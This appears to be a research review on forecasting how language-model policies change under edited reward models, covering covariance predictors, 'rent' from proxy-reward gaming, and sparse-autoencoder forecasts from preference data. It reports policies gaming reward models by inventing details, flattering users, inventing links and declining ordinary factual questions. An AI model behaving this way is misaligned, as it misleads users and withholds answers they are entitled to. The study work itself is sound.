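The first-order rule assumes small changes. If headers raise the reward by one unit and β = 0.1, it forecasts that they will go from 40% of responses to 280%. When changes are large, the rule can also get their direction wrong. Shapira and colleagues show that a few responses with extremely high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose 40% of responses agree with a user's false belief, and that a tenth of these score 3 while the rest score −0.5. Responses that correct the user all score 0. Agreement has the lower average, −0.15, so the rule forecasts less of it. With β = 10, agreement does fall slightly, to 39.8%. With β = 1, it rises to 63%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the responses that score 3. The exact formula can predict this rise, but only if the sample contains enough of the high-scoring responses.

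Sampling is a separate problem for rare features. The derivation assumes the policy's whole distribution is known, but Wang and colleagues trained on 64 prompts per step with eight responses each. If 40% of responses to every prompt have headers, about 98% of these groups of eight contain responses both with and without them, so training can compare the two. If 0.1% have headers, fewer than 1% of the groups do, which is about one group every two steps. Rarity also makes the forecast less reliable, because Wang and colleagues estimated their covariances from 3,200 responses per policy, where a feature with a share of 0.1% would appear about three times. One of their features, a list of external resources, appeared in only 3% of responses, and its fitted constant was 3.9, about a tenth of the others. Their experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but a single constant for all features would have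 overstated how much this one responds.

The derivation also updates each prompt separately, as if the policy kept an independent set of probabilities for each one, but a single network answers them all. Suppose that 40% of how-to answers and 40% of letters have headers, and that headers gain one unit in how-to answers and lose one in letters. Separate updates would change the shares to 64% and 20%. If the network had to make the same adjustment for both, the gain and loss would cancel, and both shares would stay at 40%. Language models can tell a letter from a how-to question, so the real result should be closer to that of separate updates, but the covariance can't show how much one prompt's update affects another.

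Korbak and colleagues note that the optimum, π*, may lie outside the distributions that a given network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when this happens and β is small, training tends to collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses instead of approaching π*. Any habits those responses happened to share would then appear in nearly every response, regardless of how much they affected the reward.

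Two studies give some evidence on how well real training steps follow this kind of rule, though their runs rewarded checkable answers without a reward model. Both examined entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices of the next token are. In theory, entropy changes according to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between this covariance and the change in entropy, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found a close match. The covariance gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of its models, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The results may differ partly because changes between single training steps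 are noisier than changes between saved versions. The close match covers only short stretches of training, so it doesn't show that a covariance measured at the start would predict entropy at the end of a full run.

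## Can a policy's response to an edited reward model be forecast before training?

Developers who find that a reward model scores headers too highly will usually change it and train again. If the covariance rule works in practice, they could forecast the result first, using only the current policy's responses and the scores that the old and new reward models give those responses. Wang and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They built reward models with known changes and wrote down their forecasts before training policies. They also made a rival forecast from the kind of information that interpreting a reward model aims to provide, which is what the model rewards. They measured this by deleting features from responses.

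### An earlier study of the same policies

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, had already built the testbed from language models of one to two billion parameters. They trained each policy against a small reward model, whose score is the proxy reward, and used the average score of two larger reward models, the gold reward, as a stand-in for true quality. They measured both rewards in standard deviations and called the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent", after the economists' word for income gained without creating anything of value. As training went on, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

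The policies learned different behavior depending on which reward model they trained against. Two of the reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, learned from the same pool of comparisons, and each picked the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs. When asked about laws, novels and companies that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against the Llama reward model did so 17% to 30% of the time, but they had also largely stopped answering ordinary factual questions. They left 67% to 98% of those unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

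Scores on the starting policies' responses would have predicted only some of this. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it kept inventing details. The Llama reward model gave invention no advantage in the Qwen policy's responses, but an advantage of 0.56 standard deviations in the Llama policy's. Based on that advantage, the Llama policy would be expected to keep inventing details, but its rate of invention fell from 95% to 30%. Few training prompts were questions of this kind, so the policies probably carried over habits from other prompts, where the scores of these responses didn't matter.

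Flattery fits the theory better. Each reward model gave similar scores to responses that accepted a user's wrong suggestion and responses that rejected it, and the policies were about as likely to accept a wrong suggestion after training as before. However, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* made these comparisons after training, so they are explanations rather than forecasts.

### Implanting a price

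For the later study, Wang and colleagues used six policies with 1.7 billion parameters, each already trained for 600 steps with reinforcement learning. They chose four features that a program can find and delete: headers and bold text (together called "headers" below), list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. A typical response had about 16 headers and 15 list markers. About 39% of responses ended with a summary, and 3% had a resource list. A fifth feature, length, has no counterfactual price because nobody can change a response's length while keeping everything else the same.

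Wang and colleagues then needed reward models that differed only in how much they rewarded these features. They trained these models on soft labels, which give the probability that one response in a pair is better, rather than on ordinary labels, which record only which one is better. Suppose the original reward model scores a response one point higher with its headers than without them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap corresponds to a probability of 73%, so a new reward model trained on a label of 73% should learn the same gap. To raise the reward for headers by four points, they replace the label with σ(1 + 4), or 99.3%. To lower it by four points, they use σ(1 − 4), or 4.7%, which trains the new reward model to score the response higher without headers. In general, if Δ is the original gap and δ is the intended change in reward, the label is σ(Δ + δ).

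Every reward model started from the same language model and trained on the same 5,997 pairs with the same settings. Only the labels differed. Half of the pairs came from the original reward model's training data. The rest compared a response with a copy that lacked either one feature (about 600 pairs per feature) or one random sentence (another 600 pairs). The random-sentence pairs were included to hold the value of ordinary content steady. One reward model, the placebo, had labels that matched the original's score gaps on every pair. Retraining can change a reward model in unintended ways, and comparing each edited model with the placebo removes the changes they share.

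Four features, each given a high or low reward, allow sixteen combinations. Wang and colleagues built eight, chosen so that each feature had a high reward in four and a low reward in the other four, with the other features balanced within each half. This fractional factorial design halves the number of runs but can't separate some joint effects from each other. For example, it can't distinguish an effect of headers and lists together, beyond their separate effects, from a joint effect of summaries and resource lists.

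To check the implants, Wang and colleagues deleted features from fresh responses and again measured each feature's effect on the reward model's score. They required the effects of headers and lists to move in the intended direction by at least three times the typical unintended movement in the other features' effects. All 16 changes passed on responses from the original fine-tuned models, and 15 passed on responses from the policies they were about to train. The remaining change was 0.20, just below its threshold of 0.213. The implants were much weaker than designed. The intended change of four points is 1.85 standard deviations on the common scale, but the effect of headers moved by only 0.45 to 0.87 in the policies' responses. The forecasts allow for this because they use the measured scores and effects instead of the intended ones.

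Each policy trained for 50 more steps against the placebo. From that point, called the branch point, training continued in nine runs of 200 steps, one with the placebo and one with each of the eight edited reward models, for a total of 54 runs across the six policies. Runs from the same branch point shared a random seed and prompt order. Before starting any of these runs, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts at every branch point, scored them with all nine reward models and computed the forecasts.

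### What a reward model values against what a policy is paid for

The first forecast uses the weighted sum from the previous section, but replaces the reward model's score per unit of each feature with the change in that score per unit. This forecast also uses covariances from the policy's responses, which an interpretation of the reward model could not supply. The covariance predictor does not need scores for individual features, because it uses the covariance of each feature with the whole change in score.

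Wang and colleagues measured success by the share of the change that a forecast explained:

explained share = 1 − Σ (observed change − κ × forecast)² / Σ (observed change)²

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of no change scores 0%. The sums are over policies, edited reward models and features, and every change is measured relative to the placebo run. These are the results after 200 steps.

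| Feature | Forecast from prices | Covariance predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headers | 87% | 71% |
| List markers | 66% | 91% |
| Length | 7% | 84% |
| All three | 50% | 82% |

The constant κ, which converts a covariance into an amount of change, is fitted separately for each feature using the finished runs. The 82% therefore measures how well the forecast matches the pattern across edits, not whether the amounts could have been computed before training. Forecasting the direction of a change requires no fitting. For 20 of the 24 combinations of edit and deletable feature, the covariance forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 were correct. The price forecast also got 20 of 20 right, so prices alone were enough to predict which way these features would move.

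Most of the covariance predictor's advantage comes from length, and it did worse than prices for headers. In a comparison that Wang and colleagues had not planned, limited to the four deletable features, the covariance predictor explained 81% of the change and prices explained 75%.

The feature-based forecast can predict a change in length only through the features on its list, because length isn't one of them. One edit lowered the reward for headers, lists and summaries. Long responses tend to contain more of these, so the forecast was that responses would get shorter by 0.47 standard deviations, but they got longer by 1.28. The covariance predictor correctly forecast an increase, though of only 0.62, because the retrained reward model had also started to score longer responses higher relative to shorter ones. This change was broader than the particular features the labels had targeted.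 It can be detected by comparing the old and new scores of whole responses, but not by deleting headers from a response.

Measuring score drops for more kinds of deletion might have caught some of this. Wang and colleagues had also measured how much the score fell when they deleted a random sentence, and under some edits that drop had grown. Adding it to the analysis raised the share explained by score drops from 50% to 73%, while the covariance predictor stayed at 82%. A list of what a reward model rewards can therefore come fairly close to the covariance predictor, but only if someone knows what to include. In the earlier study, eight deletable behaviours and length together accounted for at most about half of the rent that the policies had gained.

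The effects of separate edits also don't add up. As the previous section showed, deleting headers and lists together lowered the score by 2.4 times the sum of the drops from deleting each separately. Averaging over repeated elements introduces another error. Dividing the drop from deleting all 16 headers by 16 gives a poor estimate of what a seventeenth would add, because each extra header raises the score less. Wang and colleagues instead used the drop from deleting a single element. That raised the explained share only from 50% to 55%, so features missing from the list seem to matter more than this error.

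The 32-point gap between the methods may overstate the difference, because the edited reward models also differed, by a factor of up to 1.56, in how widely they spread their scores over responses to the same prompt. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average of the others for that prompt and doesn't rescale the result, so a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three of the policies with the spreads equalised. The covariance predictor then explained 66% after 200 steps, against 59% for prices, and 88% against 67% over steps 20 to 30. The covariance predictor did better each time, but its lead after a full run depended a good deal on the set-up.

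All of these figures leave out two of the eight edits. Both increased the reward for closing summaries and reduced the reward for headers, and responses kept getting longer until 48% under one edit and 30% under the other hit the 1,024-token limit, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. A rule set beforehand excluded any edit if more than 10% of responses hit the limit. The exclusion didn't favour the covariance predictor, which explained 83% with all eight edits included, while the rewards for individual features explained 15%. Still, developers would most want a warning about edits like these two, and the main results offer little help in predicting which edits will make responses keep getting longer.

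### New reward models and another algorithm

Developers seldom edit how much a reward model rewards a particular feature. They more often replace the model with a better one, which changes many things at once. Wang and colleagues tested such replacements with three reward models from the earlier testbed: a Qwen model trained on 20,000 pairs, another trained on 80,000, and a Llama model trained on 20,000. The original was trained on only 3,000. They kept the values of κ from the first experiment, so the forecasts didn't depend on the new runs.

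The covariance predictor explained 66% of the change after 200 steps on three policies. All seven of its forecasts that had the same sign for all three policies were right. When Wang and colleagues fitted κ to the new runs, the predictor explained 77%, compared with 30% for prices. When they later added the other three policies, the share explained with the old κ rose to 74%. These results are better evidence than the 82%, because they include the size of the changes and because nobody designed the new reward models around four chosen features.

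The directions of the changes were easier to forecast. Formatting and length increased under all three upgrades, which someone might have guessed because RLHF usually increases both. That guess would have needed a little luck, since the baseline policy also continued training, on the old reward model, and so shared the usual drift. Not all of the forecast sizes were accurate. Under the Llama upgrade, the policies added about three and a half times as many headers as forecast, though the forecast was small enough that a modest error produces a large ratio.

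Wang and colleagues also repeated the implant experiment with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. They adjusted the covariance predictor in the same way, dividing each score by its standard deviation within the prompt. After 200 steps, the adjusted predictor explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for prices, and all 22 of its stable directions were correct. The unadjusted predictor did just as well at that point.

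### Forecasting quality, and when the forecast expires

The covariance rule can also forecast whether the policy will get better, which developers usually care about more than a feature such as headers. The calculation is the same, but it uses each response's rent in place of the feature and computes the covariance between rent and the change in score. A positive covariance means the new reward model favours responses whose proxy reward exceeds their gold reward, so rent should rise. This method requires gold scores for the sampled responses, but it doesn't require knowing which features are responsible.

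The rent forecasts and results for the six edits in the main analysis are below, in standard deviations relative to the placebo. The forecasts have no κ applied, so only their signs and order can be compared with the results.

| Price of headers | Lists | Summary | Resources | Forecast of rent | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up | down | up | same | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
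| up | down | down | up | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| up | up | up | up | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| up | up | down | same | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| down | down | down | same | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| down | up | down | up | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranks the six edits correctly except for swapping the top two, for a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation is −0.77. The edit in the last row ranked in the top two both in the forecast and early in training, but ended up the worst. A developer who ran a 30-step trial instead of computing a forecast would also have been misled about this edit.

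The reversal appeared again after Wang and colleagues equalised the spread of scores (1.00 early, −0.60 late) and under GRPO (0.89 and −0.83). Almost all of the late change came from the gold reward. On the original reward model's scale, the proxy reward changed by at most 0.02 in any of the six edits, so someone watching only that score would not have noticed the policies getting worse. The forecasts of headers, lists and length were still correct at this point, so a correct forecast of a policy's habits doesn't guarantee a correct forecast of its quality.

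Under each of the three upgrades, by contrast, rent fell and the gold reward rose, as forecast, and the forecast order of the upgrades was still right at step 200. Three items are easy to order correctly by chance, but the forecast signs were also right for all six policies. One possible reason, which Wang and colleagues point out, is that none of the upgrades lowered the price of headers, whereas the edits with the largest overshoots did. Another is that the upgrades had larger effects. The forecasts for the implanted edits were all within 0.01 of zero, whereas those for the 80,000-pair Qwen model and the Llama model were −0.065 and −0.033, so later changes in the policy would need to be larger to overturn them.

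Wang and colleagues also applied the method to 13 changes to the reward from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Seven were random audits, which replaced the proxy reward of some responses with the gold reward and usually added a fine for high rent. Four were length penalties of different strengths. The other two were an audit targeted at suspicious responses and a rule that took the lower of two proxy rewards. The forecast and observed rankings of the changes' effects on rent had a correlation of 0.97 after 100 steps. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they made the forecasts, but the calculation had no constants they could adjust to fit them. Rent should also be unusually easy to forecast, since audits lower the reward of high-rent responses by design. For the gold reward, the correlation was only 0.40.

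### Why the order reversed

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation after seeing the reversal, and they label this analysis exploratory. The five measured features don't account for the reversal, so the policies had also changed in ways that weren't measured. At the branch point, one can estimate how much rent is associated with each header, list marker and so on. By those estimates, the changes in the five features by step 200 should have lowered rent by 0.011 on average, but it rose by 0.118.

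How far each policy had moved from the branch point, measured by KL divergence beyond the placebo's, was a better guide to the late rise in rent. The rise was generally largest for the edits whose policies had moved furthest (a correlation of 0.89, and 0.77 in each of the two repeats). The two policies that moved furthest were those for which headers had lost value. At first they cut their use of headers about as much as forecast, but by step 200 they had cut it by two to three times the forecast.

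Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation on new runs. They built one reward model that raised the penalty for headers and lists and another that lowered it by the same amount, and trained three policies against each at three values of β. Policies moved further with the lower penalty in all nine comparisons. But the explanation also required the gold reward to fall in proportion to the distance, and it did not. Distance may therefore signal a loss of quality without causing it.

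The new runs also showed that the incentive itself can change during training. After 400 steps, Wang and colleagues sampled new responses and recomputed the covariances. With β = 0.02, lowering the reward for formatting now created about twice the original incentive to remove it, which fits the overshoot. With β = 0.005, the incentive had changed sign, so the reward model that was supposed to discourage formatting now encouraged it, relative to the placebo, in the trained policy's responses. They don't know why the sign changed. The original covariance was still correct for the original policy, but training had changed the policy.

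They therefore conclude that a developer can forecast the start of a run with little compute, but should track how far the policy moves and recompute the covariances at a checkpoint, particularly after lowering the reward for something the policy does often. Recomputing them can show that the incentive has changed, but only once training is under way, because the responses that change it don't exist before then.

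### How much change to expect

Even when the direction is stable, the final size of a change is hard to compute from β. The relaxation formula in the previous section implies that the early response doesn't depend on β and that the final response is proportional to 1/β. Wang and colleagues tested both predictions by increasing the reward for headers and lists and training for 400 steps. With β at 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, responses initially gained 0.150, 0.122 and 0.137 formatting elements per step relative to the placebo, so the early response was about the same. The estimated final gains were 7.4, 6.0 and 3.9 elements, so quadrupling β roughly halved the gain, whereas the formula implies it should have fallen to a quarter.

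The policies behaved as though training contained an extra penalty of about 0.0065 on top of β. Wang and colleagues suggest that finite step sizes or the algorithm's limits on each update could cause this. But in their later runs, the extra penalty was 0.0029 when they raised rewards and zero when they lowered them. Without a dependable value for the penalty, the best way to forecast the size of a policy's response is to take κ from an earlier run of the same training set-up, as they did for the upgrades.

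### What the result supports

Both forecasts use only the reward model's scores, so the study by Wang and colleagues provides no evidence that reading the model's activations would improve the prediction.

Interpreting a reward model could help researchers choose which behaviours to measure. The covariance predictor doesn't need a list of what the reward model rewards, but it does need a list of behaviours to measure in the policy's responses. It can't forecast invented laws, for example, unless someone thinks to count them. A sparse autoencoder or an automated search for biases might propose behaviours for that list, and the covariances would then show which of them the policy has an incentive to change. Nobody has tested this combination against training runs. To show that interpretation helps, it would need to predict a change in a behaviour that researchers working from scores alone had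 left off their list.

The evidence so far comes from one small testbed. The policies all descend from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward models are of similar size, and the features are ones that simple rules can detect. The gold reward comes from reward models, though language-model judges agreed with it on about 85% of pairs in the earlier study. That study also found that formatting became more common during preference training in three public series of models with seven or eight billion parameters. This suggests that larger models also learn to use more formatting, but it doesn't test the forecast. Wang and colleagues tested forecasts over the 200 steps after a branch point, starting from policies that had already trained for 650 steps.

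No other group seems to have replicated the study. The closest thing to independent support is a proof in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy that a covariance under the starting policy also sets the direction of change there. But a proof can't show how accurate such forecasts are in real training runs.

Hamidieh and colleagues instead forecast the new policy by combining policies already trained on other rewards. For each existing policy, they measure how much the log-probability of each response changed from the starting model. They fit the new reward as a weighted sum of these changes, then use the same weights to combine the policies. To check whether the forecast can be trusted, they compute a coverage score, which measures how well the sum reproduces the new reward on responses kept out of the fit. If coverage is low, the existing policies can't represent the new reward,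 and the developer should train a policy instead. When the new reward was a mixture of old ones, the combined policy often came about as close to the trained one as a second training run did. The covariance predictor is limited by its assumption that the change will be small, but this method doesn't need that assumption because it starts from policies that have finished training. It does require a collection of policies trained from the same starting model, and the language-model experiments mostly used a starting model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

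## Do the features that feedback favours match the features that change in the trained model?

Reading a reward model's internals could improve on these forecasts if its features showed which features will change in the policy. To test this directly, researchers would find the features that raise the reward model's score, match each one to a feature in the policy, and check whether the matched features become more active after training. No published study seems to have done this. Some studies examine the reward model, such as *SAFER* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to safety, and others examine the policy.

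The closest result comes from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), by researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Before training a model, they use its internal features to compare the preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset, and forecast which features will appear more often in its answers after training. They then train the model with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

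### Forecasting from preference pairs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created the dataset, Dolci, which has about 260,000 preference pairs, and used it to train its Olmo 3 models. For the main forecast, the Goodfire researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the result. The autoencoder's location is given as layer 24 in the main text and layer 20 in the appendix, with different training texts in each, so anyone repeating the work would have to ask which layer is correct.

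A single autoencoder feature is often too narrow to describe a habit. One might respond to bold text in Markdown and another to bold text in LaTeX. The researchers therefore grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts, which gave 814 clusters. For each preference pair and each cluster they computed

u = (1/n) Σ ( 1[c > 0.01] − 1[r > 0.01] )

where the sum runs over the n features in the cluster, and c and r are the shares of tokens on which a feature fires in the chosen and the rejected response. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a cluster has ten features, and six pass the 1% threshold in the chosen response but only one does in the rejected response, u is 0.5. When u is positive on average, the forecast is that the cluster will appear more often after training.

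The same quantity can show which part of the dataset favours a cluster. The researchers sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the features present in either response, regardless of which response had won, and compared the average u inside each group with the average outside it. Sorting the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses instead would guarantee large differences within the groups, even if they meant nothing.

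A second version of the forecast selects the prompts that most strongly express some cluster of features, then compares the chosen and rejected responses to those prompts. This can separate effects that an overall average would mix together. For example, if chosen responses contain more refusals overall, the model may learn to refuse only dangerous requests, or to refuse harmless requests for advice as well.

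The researchers checked both versions by sampling responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measuring how the clusters had changed. The first version matched the observed changes with an R² of 0.9, and the version based on prompts matched them with an R² of 0.58. The researchers had expected the second to do worse because many of its prompt clusters each make up only about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs), which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

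### What the 0.9 measures

An R² of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, which is very high. The comparison covers clusters of internal features, for one model and one dataset, so the figure doesn't mean that the method forecast 90% of the model's new behaviours. The responses also answer prompts from the same dataset that supplied the forecast, so the agreement may not hold for other kinds of prompt.

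The R² also reflects only relative changes. The correlation would be just as high if every cluster had moved by a tenth of the forecast amount. Wang and colleagues' forecasts had similar leeway because they fitted a constant for each feature, but they measured changes against a placebo run and compared two forecasts of the same outcomes. An R² on its own includes no comparison with a second forecast. A useful second forecast would use only length and formatting. *Anatomy of Post-Training* points out that chosen responses may activate more features because they are longer, and a model that learns to write longer answers will activate more features too. The search for groups of pairs subtracts this common effect, but a high correlation across the whole dataset could partly reflect it.

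The 0.9 does not depend on the cluster labels either, which GPT-5-mini, a language model, wrote from examples. A cluster labelled "refusal" could change exactly as forecast even if it responded to short, polite answers, because the same autoencoder measures both the forecast and the outcome. Showing that the change corresponds to a habit a user would recognise requires testing the description separately.

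The researchers did this for several behaviours. Their first method indicated that the model would learn from Dolci to comply with unsafe requests, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7% to 21.7% on a set of safety tests. The second method led them to four narrower behaviours, all of which increased: recognising which benchmark a text describes, writing an odd genre of fan fiction, inventing links in answers on sensitive subjects, and praising users who ask about physics. These are successes, particularly the fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, because hardly anyone would have written a test for it. But the researchers present these as some of the most interesting and egregious cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often the labelled hypotheses come true.

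Goodfire's own summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, is worded more confidently. It claims that the method accurately predicts what reinforcement learning will amplify, although the experiments it reports used DPO. It also claims that the method works better than having a language model read the dataset, because the language model has to guess what the policy will learn. A fair test would give both methods the same pairs and score their predictions against the same trained model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, since it is building the method into its platform, Silico, and the page invites readers to sign up.

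Ai2 (2026) has also published an account of the work, but it retells Goodfire's findings with quotations from two of the authors and adds no replication. Ai2 has a reason to favour the result, which it presents as an example of what its open data and models make possible.

### Does removing the data remove the habit?

If certain training pairs caused a habit in the model, training without them should prevent it. This is a stricter test than predicting that the habit will appear, and the results are mixed.

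Removing pairs worked well for reducing compliance with harmful requests. The researchers scored each response for refusal using a direction in the activations of the model before DPO. They found this direction by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, without using the autoencoder clusters. They then dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response's refusal score most exceeded the chosen response's. The table gives the rate of harmful responses.

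| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without those pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

The last model used a different preference dataset, and for the two smallest models 5% was the best of three settings. In three of the four models, the rate after filtering was well below its starting level. Some of the remaining pairs must therefore have trained the models to refuse, an effect that the removed pairs had masked. A single average for "refusal" can thus hide two opposing effects.

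The narrower behaviours were much harder to remove. The researchers tried filtering out pairs and using a form of reward shaping that adds a term to the DPO loss. The term attributes part of the preference to a feature, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn that feature. This table shows the best result they report for each method on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | With filtering | With reward shaping |
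| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark correctly named | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | not reported |
| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise in physics answers | 1.32 | 2.18 | not reported | 1.80 |

Filtering out 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links undid only about 15% of the increase in invented links. Removing the cluster of fan-fiction prompts raised the score slightly, to 3.91, and only a filter for particular words lowered it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports a statistically reliable improvement only for the links.

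The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in these behaviours, but the pairs they identified may not have been the main cause. The researchers suggest that other pairs taught related behaviours, and they found a larger cluster of similar fan fiction in the data used for fine-tuning before DPO. A simpler explanation may also be that DPO made the model less likely to refuse in general. The rejected response in the fan-fiction pairs was a polite refusal, so a model that refused less would write more of these stories even without being trained on those pairs.

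Formatting habits are linked in the same way. When the researchers tried to prevent one habit, such as bold text, most of their methods also reduced others, such as tables and emoji. Using autoencoder features was more specific but removed less of the formatting overall, perhaps because each feature covered only part of a habit.

Goodfire says its researchers expected DPO to increase sycophancy across the board, but their tests showed a roughly neutral effect. Predicting a generally more flattering model from the physics cluster would therefore have been wrong. Much of the usual sycophancy was there before DPO, and the dataset contained few clear examples of it outside physics.

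### From preference pairs to a reward model

Goodfire's forecast has more in common with the covariance predictor than it might seem. Suppose the policy writes two independent responses to a prompt and a judge picks one. Let w(y) be the probability that response y beats another response drawn from the policy. Then, for any feature f,

average of f(chosen) − f(rejected) = 4 · Cov(f, w)

To see why, let s be 1 if the first response wins and −1 if it loses. The difference is then s · (f(y₁) − f(y₂)). By symmetry, both terms contribute equally, so the average difference is twice the average of s · f(y₁). For a given y₁, the average of s is 2w(y₁) − 1, which has a mean of zero over all responses. The average difference is therefore 2 · Cov(f, 2w − 1) = 4 · Cov(f, w).

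If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the scores don't differ much, w(y) is close to 1/2 plus a quarter of the amount by which r(y) exceeds the average score. The right-hand side is then approximately Cov(f, r). If headers appear in 40% of responses and add one unit to the score, and nothing else affects the score, the average difference in f between chosen and rejected responses is 0.22 and the covariance is 0.24.

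One could adapt the method to a reward model by having the policy write pairs of responses, using the reward model's scores to pick the winner of each pair, and comparing the policy's internal features on winners and losers. This would still use only the reward model's scores, and the features would be the policy's. A success would therefore support reading the policy's internals before training, which is a different proposal from interpreting the reward model.

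The analogy with Goodfire's actual experiment is looser, because Dolci already existed and its pairs were not sampled from the Llama model that the researchers trained. A different group of researchers found a case where the source of the pairs matters. They used DPO to train an Olmo model on pairs about harmlessness, in which the chosen response was safer than the rejected one. The model became less safe, contrary to the natural forecast, because it learned to imitate chosen responses that were considerably less safe than what it would have written by itself. Reinforcement learning avoids this particular problem because the policy writes the responses that the reward model scores.

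The same researchers tried to forecast how training changes the values a model expresses, such as emotional depth or respect for intellectual property. For each value, they found a direction in the model's activations and compared how far the chosen and rejected responses lay along it. They used the results to rank the expected changes. The forecasts were generally better than chance, and for DPO the activations gave more consistent results than a text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text without using the policy. This is some independent evidence that a policy's internals help forecast these changes.

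It is weaker support than an R² of 0.9, though, and the researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rose and fell with the model's readiness to refuse, so predicting refusal alone could explain much of the success. The researchers did confirm Goodfire's finding that DPO made Olmo less safe. They also found that the values changed much less in Olmo's final stage of reinforcement learning, possibly because that stage rewarded answers that a program can check instead of using human preferences.

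In another experiment, they trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping reverses the sign of every feature difference but not its size, so any forecast based on averages predicts equal and opposite changes in the two runs. But values shifted more, and more predictably, when the swapped pairs taught the model, which was already somewhat safe, to be safer. The forecast used the starting model's activations but didn't measure how easily the model would move in each direction.

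A reward model also has to learn the preferences first, a step that DPO skips. Christian and colleagues' results show that two reward models can learn different things from the same comparisons. Goodfire's result doesn't measure how much would be lost in this step.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also described preference datasets with sparse features, which accounted for 67% of the predictive signal that a black-box reward model found in the data. This shows that a readable list of features can explain much of what people chose, but it doesn't show what a policy would learn from those choices. *Anatomy of Post-Training* cites the study as similar prior work and presents checking its hypotheses against a training run as its own contribution.

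### Reading the feedback back out of a policy

In 2023 and 2024, researchers trained probes, which are small predictors, on the activations of language models that had already been tuned on feedback. The probes estimated what feedback a response would have received. The researchers called what the models had learned from tuning "learned feedback patterns".

A successful probe shows that a policy's activations contain information about the reward, but not that training put it there. If the reward favours cheerful film reviews, for example, a probe could recover it from a model that was never trained on that reward, because almost any language model can tell cheerful text from gloomy text. The probe's success is evidence of learning only if the same probe does worse on the starting model. Even then, the policy might represent the rewarded property better without producing it more often.

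We can also recover a reward without using activations. Under the formula behind DPO, the reward for a response at the optimum is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. If β is 0.1 and training has made one response 20 times more likely while leaving another response to the same prompt unchanged, the first has a reward about 0.3 higher. This is what people mean when they say that a model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model.

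If the policy has not reached the optimum, the formula will give the wrong size for differences in reward. In Wang and colleagues' main runs, the fitted constants for the main features were only about a fifth to a quarter of their value at the optimum. If the same ratio held for individual responses, the formula would recover only that share of each difference in reward. The formula also needs the trained policy, so it can only explain changes that have already happened.

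### When is a feature the same feature in another network?

Comparing directions isn't enough to match a reward model's features to a policy's, because directions in two networks have no shared meaning by default. One could rotate all the activations at some point in a network and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, which would change the direction for headers but leave every output unchanged. A low cosine between the "headers" directions of two networks therefore doesn't show that they represent headers differently.

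A reward model and a policy are easier to compare when they share an ancestor, as many do, because they start with the same directions. Training can still move a direction, though. *Anatomy of Post-Training* tested this for refusal by estimating the refusal direction in the model before DPO and again in each trained model. The researchers then added different amounts of each direction to the trained model's activations and measured how often it refused. In most cases the old direction worked about as well as the new one, so it still had the same function. The exception was a method that shifted activations away from the refusal direction on some of the chosen responses during training. In the resulting model, both directions were less effective at pushing the model towards compliance.

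Features match less consistently when the comparison goes back to the base model. Researchers comparing base models with their fully trained versions found that the truthfulness direction stayed much the same and still worked when transferred, but the refusal direction changed and transferred poorly. Whether a feature survives appears to depend on the feature and on the amount of training in between, so each match needs to be tested separately.

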